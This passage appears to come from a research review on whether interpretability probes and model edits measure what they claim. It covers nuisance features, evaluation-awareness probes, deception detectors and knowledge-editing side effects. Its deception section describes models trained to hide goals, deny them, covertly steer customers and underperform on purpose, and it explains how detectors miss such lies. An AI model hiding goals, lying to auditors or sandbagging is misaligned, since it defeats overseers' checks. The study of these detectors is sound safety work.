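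Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from faulty metrics. When Chanin removed 500 features at a time, SCR and TPP scores fell as the autoencoders trained, so that a barely trained autoencoder outscored a finished one. He also built artificial data with known features, on which SCR scores correlated negatively with autoencoder quality when he removed many features. In that case, a low correlation between SCR and sparse probing would count against SCR, and averaging the two would produce a worse metric than sparse probing alone.

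## Discriminant validity of detection tasks

Two probes that agree may both be responding to something that merely accompanies the concept. High accuracy does not rule this out either, as a short proof by Klein shows. Let $T$ be 1 when the target concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let $N$ do the same for a nuisance attribute. In restaurant reviews, the target might be good service and the nuisance good food. Compare two scores:

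$$s_1 = T \qquad\qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Under $s_2$, every review with good service scores at least 1, and every review with bad service scores at most $\alpha$, which is below 1. Both scores rank all the positives above all the negatives, so both have an AUROC of 1. But only $s_2$ changes when the food changes and the service stays the same. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the four kinds of review get these scores:

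| Review | $T$ | $N$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Rewriting the sentences about food moves $s_2$ by 0.5, half as far as a change in the service does. Neither collecting more reviews nor balancing the test set would reveal this, because the ranking holds for any mixture of the four rows. AUROC starts to fall only when $\alpha$ reaches 1. To tell the scores apart, a researcher has to hold the service fixed and check whether each score still separates good food from bad. $s_2$ does so perfectly and $s_1$ does not do so at all.

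Real scores are noisy, so the proof shows only that a perfect AUROC is compatible with a large nuisance effect. Experiments are needed to determine whether real probes behave this way.

### Changing the food and leaving the service alone

Klein tested four target-nuisance pairs on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair and model, 70 standard probes were applied to the hidden states at seven depths, using differences of class means, logistic regression or a third linear method. In the three mixtures of training texts, the nuisance agreed with the target 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time.

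The main test used counterfactual edits, which change the nuisance in a text and leave the target unchanged. Crowd workers had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews. A language model wrote them for the other texts, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography or changing "doesn't work" to "fails." Two language models then judged each pair of texts, with no label showing which text was edited, and Klein kept only the pairs that both accepted. Klein also used placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to measure how far a score moves when nothing relevant has changed.

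Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in score under the nuisance edits, divided by the average score gap between the two target classes. A value of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would. For $s_2$ in the example, it is 0.5. The table gives the range among probes trained at 90 percent agreement whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best.

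| Target | Nuisance | Edits (share accepted) | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about service | Sentiment about food | 210 (41%) | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 (93%) | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | 1,427 (58%) | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | 1,083 (68%) | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

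For the worst of the equally accurate service probes in Qwen, rewriting only the food moved the "service" score 83 percent of the way to the opposite class. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. Checking that a probe responds to its target would not have caught the problem, because editing the service moved the scores of all the most accurate service probes about the whole way to the opposite class.

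Accuracy is not even a rough guide to a probe's sensitivity to the nuisance variable. Among reasonably accurate probes in Gemma, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was −0.61 for restaurant reviews and +0.38 for biographies. Choosing the more accurate probe therefore tends to reduce the nuisance effect for reviews and increase it for biographies.

In the two product-review settings, negation words occur in 64 percent of negative reviews and 30 percent of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. Yet when Klein imposed the same 90 percent agreement on both features, the typical probe was more sensitive to the first person (0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06). A probe can therefore become sensitive to a nuisance that has no natural connection to the concept if the training sample happens to link them.

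Decorrelated training, at 50 percent agreement, removed most of the systematic effect. Among the most accurate probes, the net shift stayed within 0.08 of zero for biographies and product reviews. For restaurant reviews in Qwen, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28, but only because larger shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The typical absolute shift was 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebos, though the placebo edits were also smaller. Part of the remaining effect may arise because the hidden-state directions for food and service sentiment are similar (cosine 0.65 to 0.83), so a probe for one also partly responds to the other.

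Researchers who cannot decorrelate their training data can still choose among probes more carefully. Klein selected the probe with the best AUROC on development texts in which target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and complain about the food. This requires nuisance labels but no edits. For restaurant reviews in Qwen, it lowered sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 and reduced AUROC by 0.012. Adding candidate probes that first project out the nuisance direction lowered sensitivity to 0.34 and reduced AUROC by only 0.007. Passing this selection rule doesn't prove that a probe is valid. $s_2$ would pass because it still gives a review with good service and bad food a score of 1, and the reverse 0.5.

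The edits are the weakest part of the study. The two judges showed poor to moderate agreement, and two further language models rated 12 to 22 percent of the accepted negation edits as faulty. Only 86 restaurant pairs survived the filter, and the size of the restaurant effect depends on the filter, with sensitivities of up to 1.15 when all edits are included. The ranking of the probes hardly changed, however, so the finding that equally accurate probes differ looks more reliable than any particular number. Klein also examined only linear probes and only one nuisance at a time, so a probe that is insensitive to food may still respond to the length of the review.

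### When the labels coincide completely

If the nuisance agrees with the target in every training example, the labels cannot determine which of them the probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this case with a game in which a prompt gives the model a secret bit and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a "truth probe" trained on those trials is equally a "prescribed answer" probe. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

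Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it answered every rival falsely. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. From the first score alone, an investigator could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

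The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including some labelled rival trials, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The bit also appears in the prompt, and the probe may just be reading a retained copy of it. A probe can also follow the right label even when the labels overlap perfectly. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth.

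The early-layer truth probes of Poulis and colleagues, which ranked negated sentences backwards, probably failed for the same reason.

### How the wording of a prompt shapes a probe

A nuisance can also enter through the prompts that researchers use to define a concept. To detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, they commonly use the mean difference between prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. This method does not specify how to word the announcement.

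Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, paired each of six test framings with each of six ordinary-use framings, keeping the task text identical across all 36 pairs. On four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the framing. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both results fall within this range.

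Correlations over four models are volatile, but the slope for a given framing largely recurred on a separate half of the test items, so sampling noise is not the main explanation. The directions also varied mainly with the framing. Two directions from the same framing but different items had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framings had a cosine of only 0.37.

Noël analyzed the scores with generalizability theory, an extension of classical reliability that divides the error among its sources. Differences between models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance. The reliability of a ranking based on one framing was 0.018, and unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because the order of the models changed with the framing. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

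The test items themselves are confounded by format, since the "testing" items are multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" items are requests from real users. A classifier using only which words occur could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task by shuffling the labels that define a direction. The resulting directions reached 70 to 116 percent of the scores in one of the earlier studies.

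The exact variance shares come from four models and a designed set of framings. They changed when Noël repeated the analysis on two other model families, though the model's share remained small in both. These results do not show that models lack a representation of being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may respond to the layout of benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) is more favorable, reporting that a probe built from simple pairs of prompts generalizes to unseen benchmarks. This evidence is limited because the unseen benchmarks still look like benchmarks, and the probe may be responding to their format. A harder test would rewrite real users' requests as multiple-choice questions and benchmark questions as casual requests, then check whether the probe's score follows the format of the request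 or its source.

### Information the model may not use

A probe that is unaffected by nuisance features of the text might still detect information that plays little part in the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) examined a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the hidden states into features, then ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's "True" or "False" answer. The top 200 features in each ranking had 22 in common, well above the 2.4 expected by chance but still a small minority.

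Removing 16 shared features flipped 13 percent of the answers. Removing 16 of the probe's other leading features flipped 6 percent, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1 percent. Part of this difference is expected, because the shared features were selected for their influence on the output. On held-out statements the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe's other leading features. Still, removing those other features changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones, but flipped fewer answers.

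In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and only 4 flipped the other way. Tiwari and colleagues argue that removing the features takes away evidence for "True," but a general tendency to answer "True," which psychologists would call acquiescence, could also produce this pattern.

A direction can also matter to behavior without being a good detector. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that the direction with the strongest effect in Qwen3-VL-8B distinguished two kinds of task with an accuracy of only 0.540, while random directions averaged 0.825. When random directions do that well, decoding accuracy is almost useless for identifying which direction matters. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found a mismatch between detection and control for deception.

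### What a deception detector might be detecting

Nuisances are a serious problem for deception detectors because researchers rarely catch a model deceiving anyone spontaneously and have to arrange examples. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Arranging examples of it also introduces other features that a detector could learn instead.

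| What the score may track | How it enters the examples | A comparison that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | A prompt gives the model a dishonest character | The same character telling the truth |
| A stated falsehood | Deceptive answers are false and honest ones are true | An honest mistake, or a true statement chosen to mislead |
| Topic | Deceptive examples concern fraud or secrets, and honest ones everyday requests | Honest and deceptive answers to the same question |
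| Awareness of being tested | Scenarios that invite deception look contrived | Honest answers in equally contrived scenarios |

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) explained 70.6 percent of the variance in deception probes' performance, while training data explained 2.5 percent. The paper concludes that the probes capture an intent to deceive. Given Noël's results, it is at least as plausible that they respond to the wording of the instructions.

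von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the role-play explanation with 15 characters, among them a flat-earther and a medieval physician. At first, the false answers came from the characters and the true answers from the ordinary assistant, so the system prompt alone revealed the label. Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. Then von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the character's prompt. A probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and one trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A probe called DolusChat hardly changed (0.906 to 0.901). Its training data pair true and false answers to the same prompt, so the prompt could not have taught it the label.

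But DolusChat failed another test. In one item, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers were "(13)," which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]," which is wrong but in the right format. DolusChat scored 0.032 on such items, so it almost always ranked the wrong answers in the right format as true. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.4, and the remaining one ranked answers in reverse on several other tests.

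von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe partly on questions for which the instructions demand the false answer. It scored 0.976 with both answers under the character's prompt, and 1.000 on tests for obedience, for the likelihood of the answer and for agreement with a character's beliefs. The perfect scores are unsurprising because they had designed the training data to separate truth from such nuisances. The 0.976 is more informative. They expect that other nuisances remain, with good reason: on Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three nuisance tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

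Whether these results count as failures depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says. Someone who defines lying by the character's beliefs would say that a flat-earther character lies by calling the Earth round, and would read a score of 0.328 as weak success.

### Why trustworthy labels are hard to get

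Smith and colleagues identify three obstacles to labelling any single example. One is that deceptive behavior may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner will believe. Researchers have trained a model to answer falsely whenever the user's name is Alice, and its behavior may be no more strategic than the dog's. To find out, a researcher has to vary the situation and see whether the behavior depends on what the target would believe.

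Role-play is another obstacle. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would most likely write the benchmark's prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The data may therefore reflect both role-play and awareness of being tested.

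A prompt may also change what the model takes to be true. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the benchmark's characters. Gemini's false statement about its identity might therefore be sincere in that context, even though it answers correctly elsewhere. Smith and colleagues count a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. This definition is hard to apply to models because their behavior changes so much with context and their goals are uncertain.

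The usual workarounds also have problems. If researchers label responses using the model's written reasoning, they mark every deception that the reasoning doesn't state as honest, so a detector of openly stated plans would look perfect. Researchers can train a false belief into a model, but they still have to check that the training worked. Examples from ordinary use are less contrived, but they allow more competing explanations.

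A model's self-reports are not an easy criterion for validating probes. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate four of their own states, such as interest and focus, from 0 to 9. A model's rating of a state was more closely related to the probe for that state than to the probe for some other state in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Asking the question also shifted the probe scores considerably.

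Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to address the labelling problem in *Did you lie?* by training 13 models to hold a hidden belief that appears in their reasoning but not in their answers. One model reasons that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. Three detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told the models to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these trained lies (chance is 0.5). Badly placed thresholds explain part of the drop. One probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75, so it still ranked the answers better than chance.

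A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs, a circularity they acknowledge. Showing that a model believes the opposite of its answer is itself a form of lie detection, so a test with verified labels can contain only lies that some method already detects.

The best recent result, from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), avoids the question of intent by aiming to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, whose labels mostly follow from the text, and then tested them on cases where the text does not reveal the label. In these cases, two trained models deny the same hidden goal in the same way, but only one has it. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials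 with an AUROC of 0.995, which neither topic nor wording can explain.

The probe might still have responded to some other difference between the two models, and another experiment helps to rule this out. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company and to behave normally toward customers on a free plan. The model denies the goal to both groups. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 for denials to business customers but 0.75 for denials to free-plan customers, of which it flagged only 2 percent. The weights and the goal are the same for both groups, so a probe that merely recognized either would have flagged both kinds of denial. They suggest that the persona the free plan activates does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would not find the goal.

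The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 on five of eight such models and lowest, at 0.63, on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not hold the belief in that context, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behavior. They may be right, but the explanation needs evidence about the belief that does not come from the probe. Otherwise, any missed lie could be attributed to the absence of a belief, and none would count against the probe. A simpler method, which uses the model's probability of admitting the lie in reply to a follow-up question, did as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

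### When a correlate is good enough

A detector that does not isolate deception may still be useful to an auditor who has other ways of checking each alarm, if its score tracks misbehavior in general. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope, in contrast to the strong hope that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes. Klein's proof lends the weak hope some support, since $s_2$ ranks every positive above every negative no matter how common the nuisance is.

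However, using a detector usually requires a threshold. Suppose the target and the nuisance always occur together in the data used to set it. The only values of $s_2$ are then 0 and 1.5, and a cautious auditor might choose 1.25 to avoid false alarms. That threshold makes no errors on this data, but it misses every later case in which the target occurs without the nuisance, because those cases score 1.

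If the score tracks only the correlate, the ranking also fails. For example, a detector might respond only to role-play. If 90 percent of the lies and 10 percent of the honest answers in the test set involve role-play, the detector catches 90 percent of the lies with 10 percent false alarms, an AUROC of 0.9. If only 10 percent of the lies and 10 percent of the honest answers involve role-play in use, the same detector catches 10 percent of the lies with 10 percent false alarms, which is no better than chance. No one could predict this drop from the test score alone.

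The reply also fails when developers train a model against the detector, since training could remove the role-play and leave the lying. It fails for comparisons between models, where a difference in average score may reflect a difference in the nuisance, and when a low score has to count as evidence of honesty. An auditor can investigate a false alarm, but a safety argument that a model has no hidden goal relies on low scores, and a detector of role-play also gives low scores to lies told out of character.

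## Discriminant validity of editing tasks

A probe meant to detect good service can respond to good food, and an edit can make a model more truthful without changing whatever governed its truthfulness before. To help detect such problems, researchers can make a comparable edit elsewhere in the network and see whether editing the claimed location works better. They can also check what else the edit changed.

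### Good edits in arbitrary places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made the comparison between places for truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people tend to get wrong because of common misconceptions. They began with a published method called inference-time intervention:

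1. Run the model on questions paired with truthful or untruthful answers, and record the output of every head at the last token.
2. Train a separate probe on each head and keep the 16 heads whose probes are most accurate.
3. For each of these heads, compute the mean difference between truthful and untruthful examples, and scale it by how much the head's output varies in that direction.
4. Add the resulting vectors to the heads' outputs, at a chosen strength, for every token the model generates.

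Judge models graded the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score multiplies the two grades because a model can avoid falsehoods without being informative if it never commits to an answer.

Wang and Veitch then repeated the last two steps on 16 random sets of 16 heads. The probed heads scored far higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. Most readers would take this as good evidence that the probed heads encode truthfulness.

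But the probes and the steering vectors come from the same activations. If truthful and untruthful examples hardly differ at some head, its probe will be inaccurate and its mean difference will be mostly noise. The experiment therefore compared good edits at the probed heads with bad edits at the random ones, and edit quality alone could explain the difference in scores.

To separate the two explanations, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location. They arranged the data as pairs of answers to the same question and trained the edit to make the truthful answer more likely relative to the untruthful one, up to a limit (an objective called IPO). If $o$ holds the outputs of all the heads in a layer, $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the running total, and $H$ is the set of heads under test, the edit changes the layer's result from $r$ to

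$$r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in H} W_h\, b_h$$

Training sets the vectors $b_h$, which determine what the edit adds through each head, and the vector $a$, which determines how strongly the edit acts on each input.

When it could use every head, the trained edit was far better than the standard intervention, achieving a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness. It did about as well when confined to the 16 probed heads, and often just as well when confined to the random sets that had looked poor before.

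Sixteen heads might give an edit too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five heads had high probing accuracy. A 95 percent interval around 5 out of 24 runs from about 7 to 42 percent, which would mean between 70 and 430 heads in the model. With so many alternatives, we cannot call any one head *the* location of truthfulness. The heads are not interchangeable, though, since 19 of the 24 did not match full fine-tuning.

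The single-head edits were also not confined to one head. As Wang and Veitch describe the method, they restricted $b$ to the chosen heads but not $a$, so an edit that writes through one head can still read from all 32 heads in its layer and might pick up information about truth from the other 31. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) suggests that letting an edit depend on the input matters. In its experiments, random directions with a fixed strength gave modest gains on only three tasks. When the strength depended on the input, random directions also partly worked on film reviews, though they still failed on three other tasks. This weakens the claim that a single arbitrary head is enough, but it isn't evidence in favor of the probed heads, because their edits could also read from the whole layer and did no better.

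The probed heads did slightly better on only one measure, a multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers instead of grading what it writes. Wang and Veitch say these heads may be specially related to what the model "knows," but they do not consider the result rigorous evidence even for that.

### Beyond one behavior in one model

A single counterexample refutes the rule that a successful edit identifies a location, but it cannot show how often the rule fails. Truthfulness may be especially easy to induce from many places. For instance, truthful answers to trick questions tend to be cautious, and editing any of many heads might make a model more cautious. A particular fact or skill could be harder to induce by editing an arbitrary head.

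Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, made a similar comparison for fine-tuning. They located the 800 weight matrices that mattered most for a task in Mistral-7B, froze everything else, and trained the model on that task while trying to preserve its performance on a second one. As a control, they trained 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP components. Both versions beat unrestricted fine-tuning on arithmetic, but the located matrices had no substantial advantage over the random ones. They reached the same conclusion on four other tasks, including sentiment and pronoun gender. The benefit seems to come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

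They explain this by arguing that circuits move during training, so a map of the original model soon goes out of date. In support, they found a clear advantage on arithmetic when they chose the matrices from the circuit of a model that had finished fine-tuning. They also argue that localization looks more useful for factual knowledge because MLP circuits move less, but their direct test of that idea provides weak evidence. When they trained the model to forget biological knowledge, the located matrices scored 0.736 for forgetting and the random ones 0.716. For the skill of completing repeated patterns, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952.

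Other work on factual knowledge has found larger differences. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to change which sport each model associates with an athlete. They compared edits to two kinds of location: components that causal tracing and related methods identify by their effects on the output, and the MLP layers that appear to look up the fact. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes at each layer to name the sport and looked for where accuracy rose fastest. They trained a separate edit for each location, and the main locations had equal numbers of weights, so the comparison avoids the most serious part of the problem with inference-time intervention.

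When Guo and colleagues edited facts about 16 or 64 athletes, only the edits at the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions. These edits beat those at other locations by more than 40 percent in how often the model chose the new answer. But when the task was to reassign everyone who plays one sport to golf, most locations did about equally well. The advantage of editing the lookup layers therefore depended on the task, even with the same models and the same kind of fact.

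*Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports another case in which location mattered, this time in LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text. Training the MLP layers with the largest tracing effects made the model forget selected people while it retained most other knowledge. Training random layers caused similar forgetting only as the model's other knowledge collapsed. Some attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but training them caused almost no forgetting, so a researcher who relied on tracing alone could have chosen either type of layer.

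These results show that it is hard to guess without a control whether location matters to editing, and that the control edit must be trained as carefully as the edit at the claimed location. They don't show that location is irrelevant to editing in general.

### Paraphrases and neighbors

An edit at the right place can still change too much or too little. Hase and colleagues used two scores for this alongside the rewrite score. Let $p$ and $p_{\text{edited}}$ be the model's probabilities before and after the edit, $s$ the subject, $r$ the relation and $o'$ the new, false answer. If $r'$ is a rewording of the relation, then

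$$\text{paraphrase score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o' \mid s, r') - p(o' \mid s, r')}{1 - p(o' \mid s, r')}$$

A score of 1 means that the edit fully carries over to the new wording. If $s'$ is a neighboring subject, which should keep its old answer, then

$$\text{neighborhood score} = 1 - \frac{\left|p_{\text{edited}}(o' \mid s', r) - p(o' \mid s', r)\right|}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \left|p(o' \mid s', r) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|}$$

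The denominator is the largest possible change. Suppose an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome also raises the probability that the Louvre is in Rome from 0.02 to 0.30. The change is 0.28 out of a possible 0.98, so the neighborhood score is 1 − 0.28/0.98, or about 0.71.

Of the two scores, the neighborhood score is the discriminant one, but it detects only a small share of the possible unintended changes. It measures only the probability of the new answer. If the edit made the model place the Louvre in London, the probability of Rome would hardly change and the score would stay near 1. The neighbors also share the original relation and answer, so testing them doesn't check whether the model still gives the right height for the Eiffel Tower.

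Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, looked for side effects on the same subject. Their benchmark, later one of Karvonen and colleagues' metrics, takes a feature that supposedly encodes one attribute of a city, such as its continent, and swaps in the value that the feature has for another city. The score is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

where Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended and Iso is the share of tests on other attributes in which the answer stays the same.

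On Llama2-7B, the best method, which was trained on both requirements at once, scored 60.1 percent on unfamiliar entities. A sparse autoencoder scored 48.6 percent, and replacing the whole hidden state scored 40.5 percent. The benchmark generally keeps only facts that the model gets right, so an edit that did nothing would have an Iso near 100 and a Cause near 0, for an average of about 50, slightly better than the autoencoder. Because the average hides the difference between an edit with no effect and one that changes everything, any report of the result should include both Iso and Cause.

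Some failures on the benchmark probably come from the model rather than the method. The five supervised methods had different training objectives, but none could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. They could separate language from continent. In other cases, a "side effect" is correct. If an edit changes a city's country to Japan, its continent should change to Asia as well. Researchers therefore have to decide which changes should follow from an edit before they count side effects.

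### Features that respond to one concept and steer several

A good detection score does not guarantee a clean edit. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how the two are related in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar that let them set four concepts separately: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the models' activations for these sentences and measured how each feature related to each concept.

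By the detection measures, the features looked well separated. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over several features, and it generally took about ten of them to read a concept as well as possible. Mueller and colleagues then took the feature most correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its maximum activation. They used probes on the final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in value $j$ when they steer the feature for value $i$, then

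$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where the sum covers only values of the *other* concepts. Steering toward science should make news less likely, so that change does not count against the feature. A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect. The table gives the results for training data in which science and positive sentiment were only weakly correlated (0.1).

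| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, mean (best feature) | Gemma-2-2B, mean (best feature) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but that sum has many terms. If the sum covers every value of the other three concepts, a feature that moved everything equally would score only 0.11 to 0.14. Typical features therefore favor their target, but they also affect other concepts considerably. Increasing the correlation in the training data to 0.9 raised some scores and lowered others.

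The features that best detect a concept may not be the ones that best control it, which could explain the poor selectivity. Mueller and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing features according to their estimated effect on the final probes. The effects became much larger, but selectivity fell slightly.

They also steered two features at once, and the result almost exactly matched the sum of the features' separate effects ($R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00). Interactions between features therefore do not explain the side effects. This result is close to guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoders, because they operate on the final layer, where the linear probes are also applied. It is more informative for the other two designs, which change a middle layer, so the change passes through the rest of the network before it reaches the probes. Two features can evidently both affect the same unrelated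 concept without interfering with each other.

The sentences are simple and cover only four concepts, and the measurement may exaggerate some of the side effects. Mueller and colleagues confirmed that each final-layer probe does not respond to the other concepts on ordinary sentences, but setting a feature to five times its maximum produces hidden states that no ordinary sentence produces. A probe might register a change in tense in those states even if the model's writing kept the same tense. Grading the generated text for all four concepts would settle whether this happens. Still, the evidence is good enough for the main lesson about validity, which is that a clean pattern of correlations between features and concepts does not predict a clean pattern of effects.

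### Damage that nobody thought to test

Knowledge edits also raise the problem of which facts to check. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the RippleEdits benchmark, which tests whether an edit changes the facts that follow from it and leaves unrelated facts alone. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the profession of Prince's sibling should change to match, but unrelated facts about Prince should stay the same.

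Such tests still require someone to list the related facts in advance. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes side effects on the same subject from side effects on facts that merely have similar hidden states and may have no obvious connection in meaning. Tests built around the edited subject often miss the second kind. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) makes the same criticism of predefined sets of related facts, and finds that popular knowledge spreads more errors.

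Similarity inside the network does seem to predict some of the damage. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compared five editing methods and found more unwanted changes when the facts to be preserved lay close to the edited fact in the edited layer. This is a correlation across naturally occurring facts, so some other property of those facts could be responsible. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) provides experimental support. It controlled, during training, how much structure a model's representations share, and found that more shared structure made unlearning do more damage to other knowledge.

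Collateral damage therefore depends on how the model arranges its knowledge as well as on the edit. A method tested on facts with overlapping representations may look less precise than one tested on facts that are easier to separate. To compare methods fairly, researchers need to test them on the same facts, including some that lie close to the edited facts in the network's hidden states and a broad random sample. A random change of the same size to the same weights would also show how much damage any edit there would do.

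### Altering a mechanism or overriding it

Even an edit that changes only its target may leave the original mechanism running. Because each layer adds to a running total, a new contribution can outweigh an old one without removing it. Suppose the original mechanism adds 5 to the score for Paris and an edit adds 8 to the score for Rome, so the model outputs Rome. If some unusual context halves the edit's contribution to 4, the model outputs Paris again. An edit that altered the mechanism would have removed the 5, and the model would still output Rome in that context.

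*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found edits that behave like the overriding kind. In one example, an edited model gave the new name for the US president when asked directly, but returned to the old one after the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, edits by ROME succeeded on 100 percent of the direct prompts. The old answer came back in 55 percent of cases when the prompt followed a Wikipedia summary of that answer, in 62 percent when it followed the old answer itself, and in 38 percent when it followed a question like the one about Biden. The test set included only cases in which at least one of three editing methods reverted, so these percentages do not estimate how often edits fail in general.

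Xie and colleagues traced the reversals to attention heads in the later layers. At the subject's last token, the new answer still ranked above the old one in the early layers, so the edit was working there. Some later heads then brought the old answer to the end of the prompt. When they set the output of those heads to zero, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57 to 36 percent, but the new answer's rose only from 16 to 21 percent. The heads therefore account for part of the reversal.

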